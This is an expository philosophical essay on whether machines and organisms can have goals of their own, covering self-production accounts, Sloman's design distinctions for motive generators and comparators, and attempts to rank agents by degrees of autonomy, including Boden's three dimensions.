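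They have a better argument, based on a simulated agent that moves left and right beneath falling shapes. They used artificial evolution to produce agents that caught circles when an outside signal was 0 and diamonds when it was 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. They then replaced the outside signal with a small oscillating circuit inside the agent, connected to its visual sensors. When a shape came into view, the circuit settled at a high or low value, depending partly on where it was in its cycle. The agent now sometimes went for circles and sometimes avoided them, and an observer might have called it capricious.

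Luck and d'Inverno would probably say that this agent generates its own goals. Di Paolo and Iizuka reply that the circuit could just as well be in another room, sending its signal by remote control. A module has replaced the human controller, and the rest of the agent is still controlled by a signal. They conclude that autonomy is a property of a whole system's organisation, and that adding a component that issues goals cannot produce it.

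The remote control shows less than they suggest. If a surgeon moved the part of a woman's brain that makes her hungry into another room and connected it to her by radio, her hunger would still be hers. They can reply that this part and the rest of her keep each other going, while the circuit and the network do not.

A second model comes closer to such mutual dependence. The agent can approach either of two lights, and each light is paired with a range of firing rates in the agent's simulated neurons. When the rates leave both ranges, the connections between the neurons change until the rates return to one of them. The agent approaches one light for a while and then switches to the other, and no single component contains the preference. But the researchers chose the ranges, and they say that neither model comes close to strong autonomy.

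They do not rule out artificial autonomy. A designer could set up conditions in which a system constitutes itself, although this may take more involvement from the designer. In an experiment they describe, Tuci, Quinn and Harvey rewarded robots only for finding a target. A light stood next to the target in half the cases and far from it in the others, and a robot could have learned over several trials which case it was in. The robots evolved to ignore the light and follow one fixed route, which worked half the time. The ability to learn evolved only after the researchers had given earlier generations an extra reward for approaching the light.

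### Goals that belong to a body

Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, requires less than self-production. He places autonomy between the roboticists' independence and the free choice of goals that many philosophers require. On this account, a system can own goals it did not choose, provided they matter to its own success or failure. A robot's goals are its own when they arise from a continuing attempt by its body and control system together to maintain homeostasis (keep its internal conditions within workable limits). For example, a robot that regulates its energy has that goal as its own, even though it is not free to ignore it.

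This explains why the cleaning robot seems to be a mixed case. Its goal of being on the dock is its own, and its goal of staying away from the top step may be too, but its goal of cleaning the kitchen is not, because a clean kitchen does nothing for the robot's body. The thermostat has no goals of its own, because it keeps the room's temperature stable rather than its own.

But a laptop with a fan also keeps its internal temperature within workable limits. If that makes staying cool the laptop's own goal, owning a goal in this sense takes very little. Haselager thinks one could go further by letting a robot's body and control system evolve together and by adding autopoiesis (self-production and self-maintenance) to homeostasis. That would exclude the laptop, but also the energy-regulating robot.

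### Is self-production all or nothing?

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo think the two sides mean different things by autonomy. Behavioural autonomy, in their terms, is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, whether the system made itself or a designer made it. The definitions from Franklin and from Luck and d'Inverno are of this kind. A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains itself as a distinct unit. The behavioural notion is so inclusive that many systems meet it trivially, while the constitutive notion is more precise but applies to almost nothing except organisms.

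They regard behavioural autonomy as continuous and suggest borrowing measures from the mathematics of dynamical systems. One measure of stability is how long a system takes to return to a state after a disturbance. For example, someone could push the cleaning robot off its path and compare its recovery time with that of last year's model. They concede that other criteria, such as goal generation, are still too vague to measure. In 2007 they concluded that artificial agents had become more autonomous in behaviour since the early 1990s, but that most research had not addressed constitutive autonomy.

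Researchers disagree about whether constitutive autonomy also comes in degrees. Varela held that a system either is autopoietic or is not, depending on whether its circle of production closes, and that "there are not and cannot be intermediate systems". Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo quote an opposing view from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who defines an autonomous system as one that actively contributes to its own persistence, and such contributions differ in kind and degree. Barandiaran and Moreno similarly say that autonomy involves a growing number of self-generated constraints, which are structures, such as a membrane, that channel what happens in the system.

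López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose a way to rank systems without a single scale. They start from a formal model of a self-producing system and delete specified relations from it to get weaker models. One system ranks above another if it keeps all of the other's relations and has at least one more. If one system can repair its boundary but not its catalysts, and another can do the reverse, neither ranks above the other.

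Varela and Bickhard can both be right, because the processes by which a system produces itself can form a closed loop while making more or less of what the system needs. Most mammals make their own vitamin C and humans have to get it from food, but both are alive. These degrees have little to do with self-government. A plant makes its own sugar from light and air, which no human can do, but that doesn't mean plants govern themselves better than people.

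### Language models

Recent work applying this view to AI is mostly about language models. In a 2025 journal article, Barandiaran and Almendros use three conditions for agency, all of which a bacterium swimming towards sugar satisfies. The bacterium produces itself (individuality). Its self-production makes some things good for it and others bad (normativity). It also regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to what is good for it, so it is the source of what it does (interactional asymmetry).

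Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first condition because its existence depends on outside maintenance. The system itself is hard to identify, since the candidates include the text being processed, the mathematical operations and the hardware. It fails the second because its standard of success is an error measure that people imposed in training. It partly meets the third because, although a prompt sets it going, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and added memory, planning and tools give it more influence over what happens next. They therefore classify it as an automaton, which carries out operations without supervision but cannot define its own norms.

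As evidence for the second failure, they say that a model never detects its mistakes unless prompted to look. This is out of date because, as they mention, developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the more durable point that a model cannot determine whether an output succeeded without a signal from outside. A model that checks its own work still applies a standard it got from training, just as a bacterium applies a standard it inherited. Whether that matters depends on whether an inherited standard can be one's own.

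By contrast, *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* credits AI agents with "synthetic teleology" because they generate, rank and modify their own objectives through feedback. On this account, a system has a goal to the extent that it keeps bringing its expectations and results into line. The account draws on the free-energy principle, which describes living things as minimising the gap between expected and actual sensory input. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to such theories because similar descriptions may also fit pendulums, candles and power grids, and so cannot identify the systems that produce their own norms.

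### Own goals, or only needs?

According to *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), biologically inspired accounts hold that a system's goals are its own because they help to keep it alive. These accounts give up premise 4, the demand for choice, which no organism meets because none chose its metabolism. A bacterium gets its first enzymes, membrane and genes when another bacterium divides. It may later replace nearly every part through its own activity, which the robot cannot do, but it does so under inherited instructions. If an inherited design prevented self-government, the bacterium could not govern itself any more than the robot could.

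Self-production does explain why organisms have needs. Poison is bad for a bacterium regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas a robot vacuum's flat battery is bad mainly for the people who use it. But an oak needs water without having water as a goal in any sense that matters to self-government. Some goals also conflict with needs. A hunger striker's refusal to eat endangers her life, yet it seems more fully her own than her hunger does.

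Requiring autonomous agents to be precarious also has a strange consequence. If surgeons gradually replaced every part of a woman's body with parts that never wear out, she would no longer have to maintain herself. On this view she would therefore lose her autonomy, even if she went on thinking and deciding as before.

In response, some defenders look for self-maintenance above the level of metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water that carves it deeper. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But when many habits depend on one another, they form an identity that actions can support or damage, and this identity sets the standards of success for goals. The hunger striker's refusal to eat may sustain her identity even while it harms her body. The surgeons' patient would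 also keep her autonomy, provided her habits would still die out without use.

This is a much better account of why a goal is someone's own, but it weakens the case against machine autonomy. If a web of habits is enough, an agent doesn't need a metabolism, and Di Paolo and Iizuka allow that artificial autonomy may not require a fully autopoietic system. The cleaning robot would still not count as autonomous, because its drives would persist whether or not it acted on them.

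The account also doesn't distinguish the brainwashed woman from her sister. Both women produce and maintain their bodies, and thorough brainwashing would leave a web of habits that sustains itself as well as anyone's. Any difference between them must lie in how their minds work or how their minds came to work that way, and a test for self-production is too coarse to detect it.

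## What did Sloman argue about free will?

On 1 June 1988 Aaron Sloman, then at the University of Sussex, sent a long message about free will to an electronic discussion list for AI researchers. AIList Digest (1988) carried it on 10 June under the heading "How to dispose of the free will issue". The AISB Quarterly, a British AI society's magazine, later printed it as a two-page article, *How to dispose of the free will issue* (1993).

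Most of the message lists ways in which one agent's mind can differ from another's. Luck and d'Inverno's definitions depend on whether an agent has motivations at all, and the test for self-production depends on whether it makes its own parts. Sloman was instead interested in how an agent forms motives, compares them and sometimes changes the mechanisms that produce them. He wrote about freedom rather than autonomy, but both raise the question of what has to be true of an agent's motives for its actions to be its own.

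### One line or many

Sloman thought that much of the discussion of free will depended on the assumption that a well-defined line separates systems that choose freely from systems that don't. He labelled this assumption (A). People can share it and still disagree about which side humans are on. For example, in the same issue of AIList Digest, the statistician Herman Rubin passed on an argument that we should behave as if we have free will, because if we don't have it, it doesn't matter. The argument works only if free will is something we either have or lack.

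Sloman's objection, which comes from engineering, is that no single distinction separates systems that have free will from systems that don't. He said that anyone who examines possible designs for intelligent systems in great detail will find many smaller distinctions, each corresponding to a decision that a robot's designer could make either way. In many cases evolution has probably produced both options. Sloman called these differences design distinctions. Instead of asking which systems are free, he wanted to ask what designs are possible for agents and how each design affects what determines an agent's actions. He defined an agent as a "behaving system with something like motives", but put off explaining what that meant.

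Sloman did not object to everyday talk of free will. Suppose a man went to a wedding with his wife, and a friend asks whether he went of his own free will or she made him go. If he says he went of his own free will, he is denying that he was subject to influences such as threats or nagging. He is not claiming that nothing caused him to go, and his answer can be true even if he went because he likes dancing. Assumption (A) sorts whole systems into two classes, but the everyday phrase distinguishes two explanations of what one person did on one occasion, so it may apply when a man goes to one wedding and not when the same man, with the same mind, goes to another.

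Sloman didn't say which influences the phrase excludes, and they probably vary with the situation. Friends may count nagging as one, but it would not get anyone out of a contract. Brainwashing is a harder case. A woman brainwashed by a cult will sincerely say that she joined of her own free will. Most people would say she is wrong, although nobody was forcing her when she signed the form. They are treating brainwashing as an excluded influence, but the everyday meaning of the phrase doesn't explain why they should.

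### Motive generators and motive comparators

Many of Sloman's design distinctions concern motive generators, which produce new motives, and motive comparators, which settle conflicts between motives. His examples of generators include thirst, sex, curiosity, political ambition and aesthetic preferences, and he noted that a generator could be hardware or software. In the cleaning robot, the mechanism that monitors the battery and produces the goal of being on the dock is a motive generator, and the strongest-drive rule is a motive comparator. A built-in drive is one kind of motive generator, but an agent may acquire others, as some people acquire a political ambition in middle age.

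Sloman referred readers to two earlier papers for more about these mechanisms. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) explained emotions as the product of interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something triggers a motive generator, the new motive can disturb processes that the agent's other motives started. For example, a woman who smells smoke while writing a letter will stop writing, and she may find it hard to start again even after seeing that it was only the toast. Sloman and Croucher concluded that understanding emotions requires studying the design of a whole mind.

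Sloman's other paper, from 1987, introduced "motivators" as a general term for whatever tends to produce, modify or select between actions in the light of beliefs. Generators and comparators are both motivators. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, set out how such parts could work together. The agent very quickly computes a rough measure of a new goal's importance and urgency, called its "insistence". A filter then blocks goals that are not insistent enough, and its threshold varies with what the agent is doing. For example, a surgeon who is operating does not start considering lunch, but would probably notice a fire alarm. If a goal gets past the filter, the agent can assess it more carefully, working out how much it matters, how soon it will be too late, what the agent would have to give up for it and whether this is a good moment. The order can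 vary, and the agent sometimes plans for an insistent goal without assessing it.

To study this, Beaudoin and Sloman proposed building a robot "nursemaid" that looks after robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of power, fall ill, or start hitting one another if their play area gets crowded. Simpler robots, the nannies, watch the babies and signal problems to the nursemaid, which cannot respond to every signal. If one baby is heading for a ditch while another's battery is nearly flat, the signals give the nursemaid two goals, and there may be only one nanny free to help. The nursemaid needs a way to compare the goals. Other things being equal, it prefers older, faster and healthier babies.

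### The twelve design distinctions

Sloman listed twelve design distinctions and said there were many more. He admitted that some overlapped and many were imprecise, but thought each could become a real decision for someone designing a robot. He gave them in no particular order, so it helps to sort them by subject.

Some agents can store and compare several motives at once, while others can have only one at a time. A hungry dog that hears its owner at the door may want both to eat and to greet its owner. A toy that heads for the light until it hits a wall, and then follows the wall, never has two motives to compare.

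Agents also differ in whether all their motives come from a single top-level goal, as in a chess computer that aims to win, or from several independent sources, as in a person. Covrigaru and Lindsay later made having several independent sources a condition of autonomy, while Sloman treated this difference as one among twelve. Beaudoin and Sloman say that dropping a goal is more complicated for an agent with several independent motivators than for one with a single top-level goal. If a baby dies while the nursemaid is trying to save it, the nursemaid has to drop the goal of saving it, find out which planned actions served that goal, and reconsider any other goals that depended on it.

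In some agents, a single executive process generates all the goals. In others, the parts can generate goals independently. Sloman divided this second design into agents whose parts can pursue their own goals only when these don't conflict with their superiors' goals, and agents whose parts can sometimes override their superiors. People have something of the overriding kind, since a child who decides to hold her breath until she gets an ice cream will eventually breathe anyway. Sumpy, the file-tidying program whose layers hardly communicate, is an extreme case of independent parts, because it has no executive for them to override.

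**How the agent settles conflicts.** Some agents can assess the merits of conflicting motives and then decide which to act on. Others always act on the latest motive, and Sloman suggested that very young children and some animals might be like this. For example, a toddler might drop a toy to chase the cat, then forget the cat when a biscuit appears. An agent that assesses its motives can also reject all of them. A man who wants to shout at his boss and also wants to storm out might instead sit still.

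The same issue of AIList Digest carried a summary of Benjamin Libet's experiments, which bear on this ability. Libet found a distinctive pattern of brain activity about 350 milliseconds before people were aware of wanting to move a finger or wrist. The movement came about 150 milliseconds after that awareness, and Libet thought people could still veto it in the meantime. On Sloman's approach, these results would be evidence about how late a person can still reject a motive, which is one feature of human design, though many readers have taken them as evidence for or against free will.

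Agents that do compare their motives can use votes or numbers, as the cleaning robot does when it acts on its strongest drive. Others use qualitative rules, some innate and others learned. Beaudoin and Sloman give the example of a committee member who will not tolerate discrimination on irrelevant grounds. If he sees that a proposal would discriminate in this way, he may oppose it without measuring how bad it is. They argue that his rule need not have a number attached to it, although one could describe it as having an enormous one.

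They also argue that people often cannot choose between goals by comparing numbers. Suppose one goal is good for your health and another for your friendships. Even if you could score the first for health and the second for friendship, you would have no common scale for comparing the scores. If there were such a scale, they say, people's preferences would be transitive: anyone who ranked a run above a party and a party above a nap would also rank a run above a nap. People's preferences are not always transitive, which is good evidence that people don't use one fixed scale. But people could still be using scores that change with the circumstances, as the strength of the robot's charging drive does.

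An agent's experience may modify its generators and comparators. For example, a girl who grows up among musicians may come to want things she would never have wanted otherwise. In other agents these mechanisms may be fixed for life, as Sloman presumed they are in many animals. A moth, for instance, probably never learns to dislike lamps.

When generators and comparators change, genes may be partly responsible, as at puberty. A boy of fourteen has motives that he did not have at nine, and he did not learn all of them. In another design, generators and comparators change only through the agent's interactions with its environment and the conclusions it draws from them. A cleaning robot could have either design. If its makers programmed its cleaning drive to double in strength after two years, the change would be similar to those at puberty.

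The opinions of others may also affect what an agent comes to want. According to Sloman, some agents are designed, or have evolved, so that approval and disapproval change their generators and comparators, while others respond only to how things affect them. For example, one child might lose the urge to pull the cat's tail because her father disapproves, and another because the cat scratches her. It is hard to say which child is freer. Sensitivity to approval lets parents and friends educate a child and helps her learn to avoid mistakes without making them first, but it also lets a cult change what she wants.

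**What the agent can inspect and understand.** Some agents can explicitly examine, analyse and change their own generators and comparators. In others, these change only as an uncontrolled side effect of something else, as in addiction. Sloman added that a similar distinction applies to motives themselves. One person may be on both sides of it. A smoker did not plan to acquire a craving, but she may notice that it comes whenever the phone rings and start taking her calls in a room without cigarettes.

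More generally, agents differ in how much of their own states they know about and can change. Sloman pointed out that a system may be unable to change information for different reasons. The information may be in a write-protected part of memory, or the system may have no mechanism for changing stored information at all. For example, the strength of the robot's cleaning drive might be a number in a locked file, which the robot could edit with its existing software once someone unlocked the file. Its drive to avoid stairs might just be a sensor that cuts power to the wheels, with no stored setting to unlock.

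Another difference is whether an agent can extend the formalisms it uses to think about its environment, and its methods of dealing with it. Humans can, and Sloman suspected that most other animals cannot. A formalism here might be a language, a notation or a system of concepts. This ability affects motives as well as beliefs, because nobody could want to kill germs before somebody had the idea of a germ.

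Sloman noted that a designer could build an agent to decide only by what is best for its own well-being and long-term survival, or could build in mechanisms that make it consider others' well-being too. He thought that humans and many other animals have such mechanisms, as seen in sympathy and in how parents react to their offspring. So a mother who gets up at night for a crying baby is acting partly from something that evolution built in. Haselager's account ties a robot's own goals to the upkeep of its body, which would make it difficult for a robot to own a sympathetic goal. Sloman, by contrast, treated the selfish agent and the sympathetic one as two designs, without suggesting that either is closer to having motives of its own.

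### "But is it really FREE?"

Sloman then used each design distinction to define a separate notion of freedom, labelled free(1), free(2), free(3) and so on. One notion might apply to agents with several independent sources of motivation, and another to agents that can inspect their motive generators. An agent can therefore be free in one of these senses but not in another.

Comparing the cleaning robot with an imaginary chess program illustrates this. The chess program reviews its games, examines the mechanism that produces its subgoals and rewrites that mechanism. The table also includes a dog, though its entries are partly guesses about what dogs can do.

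| Agent | Several independent sources of motives | Experience changes its motive generators | Can inspect its motive generators | Built-in concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Imaginary chess program | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

Of the two, only the robot is free in the sense of the first column, but the chess program is free in two senses in which the robot is not. Sloman argued that once we know all this, the question of which one is really free has no answer, because it is about which side of a boundary each is on and no particular boundary has been specified. He thought this was one reason why so many people start by defining "free" and give incompatible definitions.

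He compared the question with asking what distinguishes living things from nonliving things. That question is perhaps reasonable when comparing trees, mice and people with stones, rivers and clouds. It becomes pointless when viruses, various complex molecules and other theoretically possible cases are included, because the ordinary concept of life is not precise enough to classify them. Biologists may introduce a precise technical concept and call it "life", but they will not have discovered where the boundary of the ordinary concept lies.

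Sloman did not rank agents by how free they are. He gave no weights to his distinctions, and for several of them, such as sensitivity to approval, he did not indicate which design would be freer. Franklin added the ranking later. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) wrote that free will is not all or nothing, and that some agents have more of it than others, or have different kinds. Sloman's argument supports the claim about different kinds, but comparing amounts would require a way to add the kinds up, which he did not offer.

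Sloman therefore objects to premise 5 of the puzzle, that autonomy is all or nothing, for a different reason than Boden. Boden thinks autonomy comes in degrees, while Sloman thinks the word has no single meaning, so it makes no sense to speak of more or less autonomy, at least until somebody specifies which difference they mean.

### What happened to determinism?

None of the twelve design distinctions concerns whether earlier events determine what an agent does. Sloman had addressed that question years before in *Physicalism and the Bogey of Determinism* (1974), which he first presented at a conference in 1971. The paper discusses the thesis that all the physical behaviour of human bodies conforms to current physics. Sloman argued that this thesis is empirical, so philosophers who try to refute it by argument alone are wasting their time, and that it does not have the alarming consequences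 they expect.

One of those consequences is that all our actions are predictable. Sloman replied that if a robot's switches responded to radiation from a lump of uranium inside it, nobody could predict which way it would turn, even though it obeyed the laws of physics. He doubted that much human behaviour depends on this sort of randomness, because people would then be much less reliable than they are.

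Another supposed consequence is that physics can explain everything people do. Sloman answered that which action someone performs depends partly on how the agent and others interpret the movements. The same movements may be a walk to the door on one day and an exercise for the physiotherapist on another. A physical explanation of a man's movements therefore explains why he walked to the door only if one adds a statement about interpretation, which is not part of physics. This seems right, but it may not reassure somebody who is worried about freedom, because physics might still fix every movement of the man's legs even if it does not describe them as walking to the door.

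In a note he later added to the paper, Sloman said that one of its themes was that any coherent notion of free will is compatible with determinism and even depends on it. The 1988 list suggests why. An agent can compare motives, learn from experience or break a habit only if its later states depend on its earlier ones in a regular way. If the cleaning robot's comparator chose at random, the strengths of the drives would not affect what the robot did.

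However, this argument requires only reliable mechanisms. A comparator that selects the stronger drive 999 times in a thousand is still a comparator, even if the remaining case is truly random. The robot with the uranium could have nearly every ability on Sloman's list if the radiation did not interfere too often. So the notions of freedom he defined are compatible with determinism, but it is too strong to say that they depend on it.

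Incompatibilists would say that this whole approach misses the point. *Fisher's Argument*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, describes one incompatibilist, Fisher, who argued against Boden and Sloman that nothing in AI could make free will possible in a deterministic universe.

The 1974 paper concerns what free will requires, while the 1988 message denies that "free will" refers to any one thing. The two can be consistent, because the summary is about "any coherent notion" of free will, which can cover free(1), free(2) and the rest.

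### Cluster concepts

Sloman (2002) later treated consciousness, emotion, intelligence, understanding and pleasure in the same way. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* described them as cluster concepts, each of which refers to an ill-defined collection of capabilities, with no definite subset necessary or sufficient for the concept to apply. Sloman acknowledged that the idea was old and mentioned Wittgenstein. He added that mental concepts are like this because they depend on tacit assumptions about a mind's architecture, meaning its parts and how they interact, and different people attend to different parts of it.

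Sloman's treatment of emotion shows how he wanted to replace one vague question with several precise ones. He divided the human mind into three layers that run at the same time. A reactive layer responds automatically to what happens. A deliberative layer considers what would happen if the agent took different actions, and makes plans. A third layer, which he called meta-management, monitors and evaluates the other two and can partly redirect them. A sudden fright needs only the reactive layer. Apprehension about tomorrow's exam also needs the deliberative layer, because the exam has not happened yet. Grief needs the third layer, because a grieving person keeps losing control of her attention, and only an agent that has such control can lose it.

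Instead of asking whether insects have emotions, researchers can ask which of these layers they have. If insects have only the reactive layer, they may be capable of fright but not of apprehension or grief. Sloman proposed the same approach to whether newborn babies can feel pain. Researchers could define many types of pain, which he labelled P5, P27 and so on, and find out which of them a baby's mind can support. He warned that this would be difficult, because neither behaviour nor brain anatomy will always reveal the architecture, but researchers would at least know what they were trying to find out.

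These numbered pains resemble free(1) and free(2), but by 2002 Sloman had become more conciliatory in one respect. In 1988 he proposed to dispose of the free will issue, and said that it would lose its interest for anyone who explored the possible designs. In 2002 he wrote that a good theory should extend and refine our existing concepts of mind, not eliminate them. Chemists still talk about iron and carbon, although they now distinguish isotopes that were unknown when the words came into use. Similarly, people might keep using "free" alongside more exact terms, even after engineers have described every kind of agent. Sloman pointed out that the analogy is limited because there is only one physical world but there are many kinds of minds. The exact terms that suit people may therefore not suit dogs or robots.

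Treating freedom as a cluster concept also allows some answers that the 1988 message seemed to rule out. If the concept refers to a loose collection of capabilities, an agent with nearly all of them is clearly free, and an agent with none is clearly not. An adult human and a thermostat differ in almost everything on Sloman's list, so we can say that the human is free and the thermostat is not, even if we can't say anything useful about the cleaning robot.

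### Could one difference still matter most?

One distinction can be the important one even if there are many. Mushrooms differ in dozens of ways, including colour and smell, but anyone about to eat one mainly wants to know whether it is poisonous. Similarly, one of Sloman's twelve distinctions might be what people have been looking for when they ask who is free.

Sloman's argument has a further premise that would block this, which is that none of the real distinctions between designs fits what philosophers presuppose when they use the term "free will". If that is true, his conclusion follows. But he did not list those presuppositions or compare each distinction with them, so the premise is closer to the judgment of someone who had thought about many designs than to something he had proved.

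Coherentists would probably dispute it, because they care about how a motive fits the agent's point of view and so have a reason to single out the ability to examine and judge one's motives. Sloman could reply that this ability is itself several abilities. An agent may be able to examine its motives but not the mechanisms that generate them, or to examine both and change neither, and he expected some of his distinctions to divide further in this way. Coherentists would still lack a sharp line, but the difference could be important without one, just as it matters a great deal whether somebody is a child even though childhood has no exact end.

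Assumption (A) requires a well-defined line, and Sloman gives good reasons to doubt that there is one. Those reasons don't count against the weaker idea that one difference matters much more than the others. Sloman expected the divisions to be "more or less significant", so one could be more significant than the rest.

Which distinctions matter can depend on why somebody is asking. A court deciding whether to punish a man may care most about whether he could assess his motives before he acted. A doctor who treats addiction may care more about whether a patient can change the mechanism that produces her craving. A parent may want to know whether a child responds to disapproval. If different purposes make different distinctions important, Sloman is right that there is no single boundary. But each of these people is asking a question that has an answer, and calling it a "non-issue" would not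 satisfy them.

The analogy with life supports the same conclusion. Doctors can usually tell whether a patient is still alive, even though viruses make it hard to give a general definition of life.

People like Strawson raise a different objection. They can draw a definite line by saying that an agent is free only if it made itself the way it is, in the respects that matter. Every possible design falls on the unfree side. Sloman cannot refute them by surveying designs, because they already expect the survey to find no free agents. He could object that their line is useless for telling agents apart, which is a serious defect for an engineer. But the question would still be answerable, since Strawson's answer is that no agent is free.

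Anyone who rejects that answer must also reject the demand for choice in premise 4 of the puzzle. Sloman's distinctions do not refute premise 4, but they show how many differences between agents it leaves out. It implies the same conclusion about a moth, a toddler and a woman who spends ten years changing what she wants.

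## Do the differences add up to degrees of autonomy?

Sloman left his design distinctions as a list. In *Artificial Minds* (1995), Franklin reproduced ten of them and turned them into degrees of free will, often saying which of two designs was freer where Sloman had only described them. Franklin attributed more free will to agents that can have several motives at once than to those that can have only one, and more to agents with several sources of motivation than to those with a single top-level goal. He also ranked agents that can inspect their motive generators above those that cannot, and agents that can extend their ways of thinking above those that have to keep the ones they started with.

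Most people would probably agree that a dog has more autonomy than a light-seeking toy, since a hungry dog with its owner at the door can either eat or greet its owner, while the toy has no such choice.

But Franklin declined to say whether agents whose motives change partly through their genes are freer than agents whose motives change only through experience. It is hard to see how anyone could, since people do not choose the hormones that change their motives in adolescence or the musicians they happen to grow up among.

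Ranking agents by autonomy therefore requires knowing which side of each distinction is freer. In the message that AIList Digest carried, Sloman wrote that each division expresses some aspect of the ordinary contrast between free and unfree, and that this contrast "can be loosely mapped" onto several of them. If so, several distinctions have a freer side, though others may not. An agent with built-in concern for others has one more source of motives than a selfish agent, which ought to make it freer, but that concern also makes it get up whenever the baby cries, which may make it less free.

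### Adding up the differences

Even if every distinction had a freer side, it would be unclear how to combine them. The following calculation, which neither Sloman nor Franklin did, shows what sort of ranking the distinctions can support.

We can score an agent 1 or 0 on each of three distinctions: whether it has several drives, whether its drives change with experience, and whether it can inspect them. We can then compare the scores of the cleaning robot, the imaginary chess program that examines and rewrites the mechanism behind its subgoals, and an adult human.

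- P (cleaning robot) = (1, 0, 0)
- Q (chess program) = (0, 1, 1)
- R (adult human) = (1, 1, 1)

Under the most cautious rule, one agent is above another only if it scores at least as high on every distinction and higher on at least one. López-Díaz and Gershenson rank self-producing systems in a similar way. By this rule, R is above both P and Q. But P scores higher than Q on the first distinction and lower on the other two, so neither is above the other. Mathematicians call a ranking that can leave pairs unranked a partial order. A dog, at perhaps (1, 1, 0), is above the cleaning robot but unranked against the chess program.

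The obvious way to rank the remaining pairs is to give each distinction a weight and add up the results.

| Agent | Scores | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 | Total with weights 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (cleaning robot) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Q (chess program) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Dog | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| R (adult human) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 |

With equal weights, the chess program (Q) ranks above the robot (P), and tripling the first weight reverses their order. For any weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, P ranks above Q exactly when w₁ > w₂ + w₃. R ranks highest whenever all three weights are positive.

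Sometimes one agent is clearly more autonomous than another, but in other cases the ranking depends on how the distinctions are weighted, and the choice of weights needs a defense. Covrigaru and Lindsay, who required an autonomous system to have several top-level goals, would presumably give the first distinction a large weight. Coherentists would give most of the weight to the third. Comparing totals could not settle this disagreement, because the totals depend on the weights.

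Totals under equal weights depend on how finely the list is divided, so equal weights aren't neutral. Suppose the ability to inspect drives is split into two items, examining them and changing them. The chess program does both, so its total rises from 2 to 3, although the program hasn't changed.

Adding up the differences also assumes that an ability adds the same amount of autonomy whatever else the agent has. This seems wrong for inspection. A woman with several drives can examine her ambition in light of her love for her children, but the chess program can examine a subgoal only by checking whether it helps to win the game.

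A longer list makes the cautious rule less useful, because the rule ranks a smaller share of the possible pairs. With n distinctions there are 2ⁿ possible sets of scores, and the rule ranks 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs. (On each distinction, the scores of the lower-ranked and higher-ranked agents can be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. This gives 3ⁿ combinations, minus the 2ⁿ in which both agents have the same scores throughout.) With three distinctions, the rule ranks 19 of the 28 pairs. With ten, it ranks about 11 per cent, and with Sloman's full twelve about 6 per cent, even if every distinction has a freer side.

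These figures are based on the assumption that all designs are equally common, which is false. In animals, abilities tend to occur together. For example, an animal that can examine its motives can usually also have several at once. Animals are therefore probably easier to compare than the figures suggest. Engineers can separate abilities that evolution has kept together, and the chess program is hard to rank because it has an advanced ability without some of the simpler ones.

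This fits Sloman's 1984 view that the range of possible minds contains many discontinuities, and so is neither a smooth continuum nor a simple division between things with minds and things without them. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe consider the ability to generate goals absolute, so they would call the robot and the chess program equally autonomous as long as each has a motivation.

### Boden's three dimensions

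In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) arrived at degrees of autonomy through a disagreement among AI researchers. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had explained an ant's erratic path as a series of simple reactions to whatever lay in front of it, and thought much of human skill worked the same way. Many people feel that an agent whose surroundings dictate its behaviour like this has little autonomy. But in the late 1980s some roboticists began to build insect-like machines that had no central plan and relied on their bodies and surroundings to produce the right movements. They called these machines autonomous, and thought a robot carrying out a programmer's plan was just a puppet.

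Boden argues that both sides were partly right, because autonomy has several dimensions. The first is how much an agent's history affects its response to its surroundings. A moth that flies at a lamp is responding to the lamp and to the body it was born with, while a dog that refuses to turn into the vet's street is also responding to what happened there last year. Boden thinks it makes no difference whether the dog has an explicit mental picture of the vet. The more an animal's past differs from that of other animals, the more individual its behaviour will seem.

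The second dimension is whether the mechanisms that control the agent arose within it or came from outside. Boden illustrates this with Boids, a computer model of flocking. Each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average speed and direction of its neighbours, and moves towards the middle of the group it can see. Together the birds form a flock that divides around an obstacle and rejoins on the other side, although none of the three rules describes a flock.

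The connection to self-government is less clear. The programmer wrote the rules that control each bird, so the birds' controlling mechanisms came from outside. The flock's behaviour arose by itself, which seems to make the flock more autonomous than the birds in it. This is odd, because the flock has no motives. Boden's better case is that of creatures that can perceive the patterns they produce. If a bird could detect the flock as such, it might start to act on what the flock was doing, and this could produce further patterns for it to detect. Boden thinks that as such levels build up, immediate stimuli have less direct influence and the animal's autonomy increases.

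The third dimension is how far the agent can reflect on its inner mechanisms and change them. The insect-like robots were no help here, so Boden turned to older AI programs that planned at several levels and could represent at one level what was happening at another. Evolved robots did well on the second dimension and planning programs did better on the third, so the machines of 1993 posed the same problem as the cleaning robot and the chess program. Boden does not weight the dimensions, so they cannot be used to decide which kind of machine was more autonomous.

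People could even dispute which end of the third dimension counts as more autonomous. Boden mentions that people often take unthinking spontaneity as a sign of freedom, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument. A jazz pianist who stopped to reflect on every phrase would play worse and would probably feel less free.

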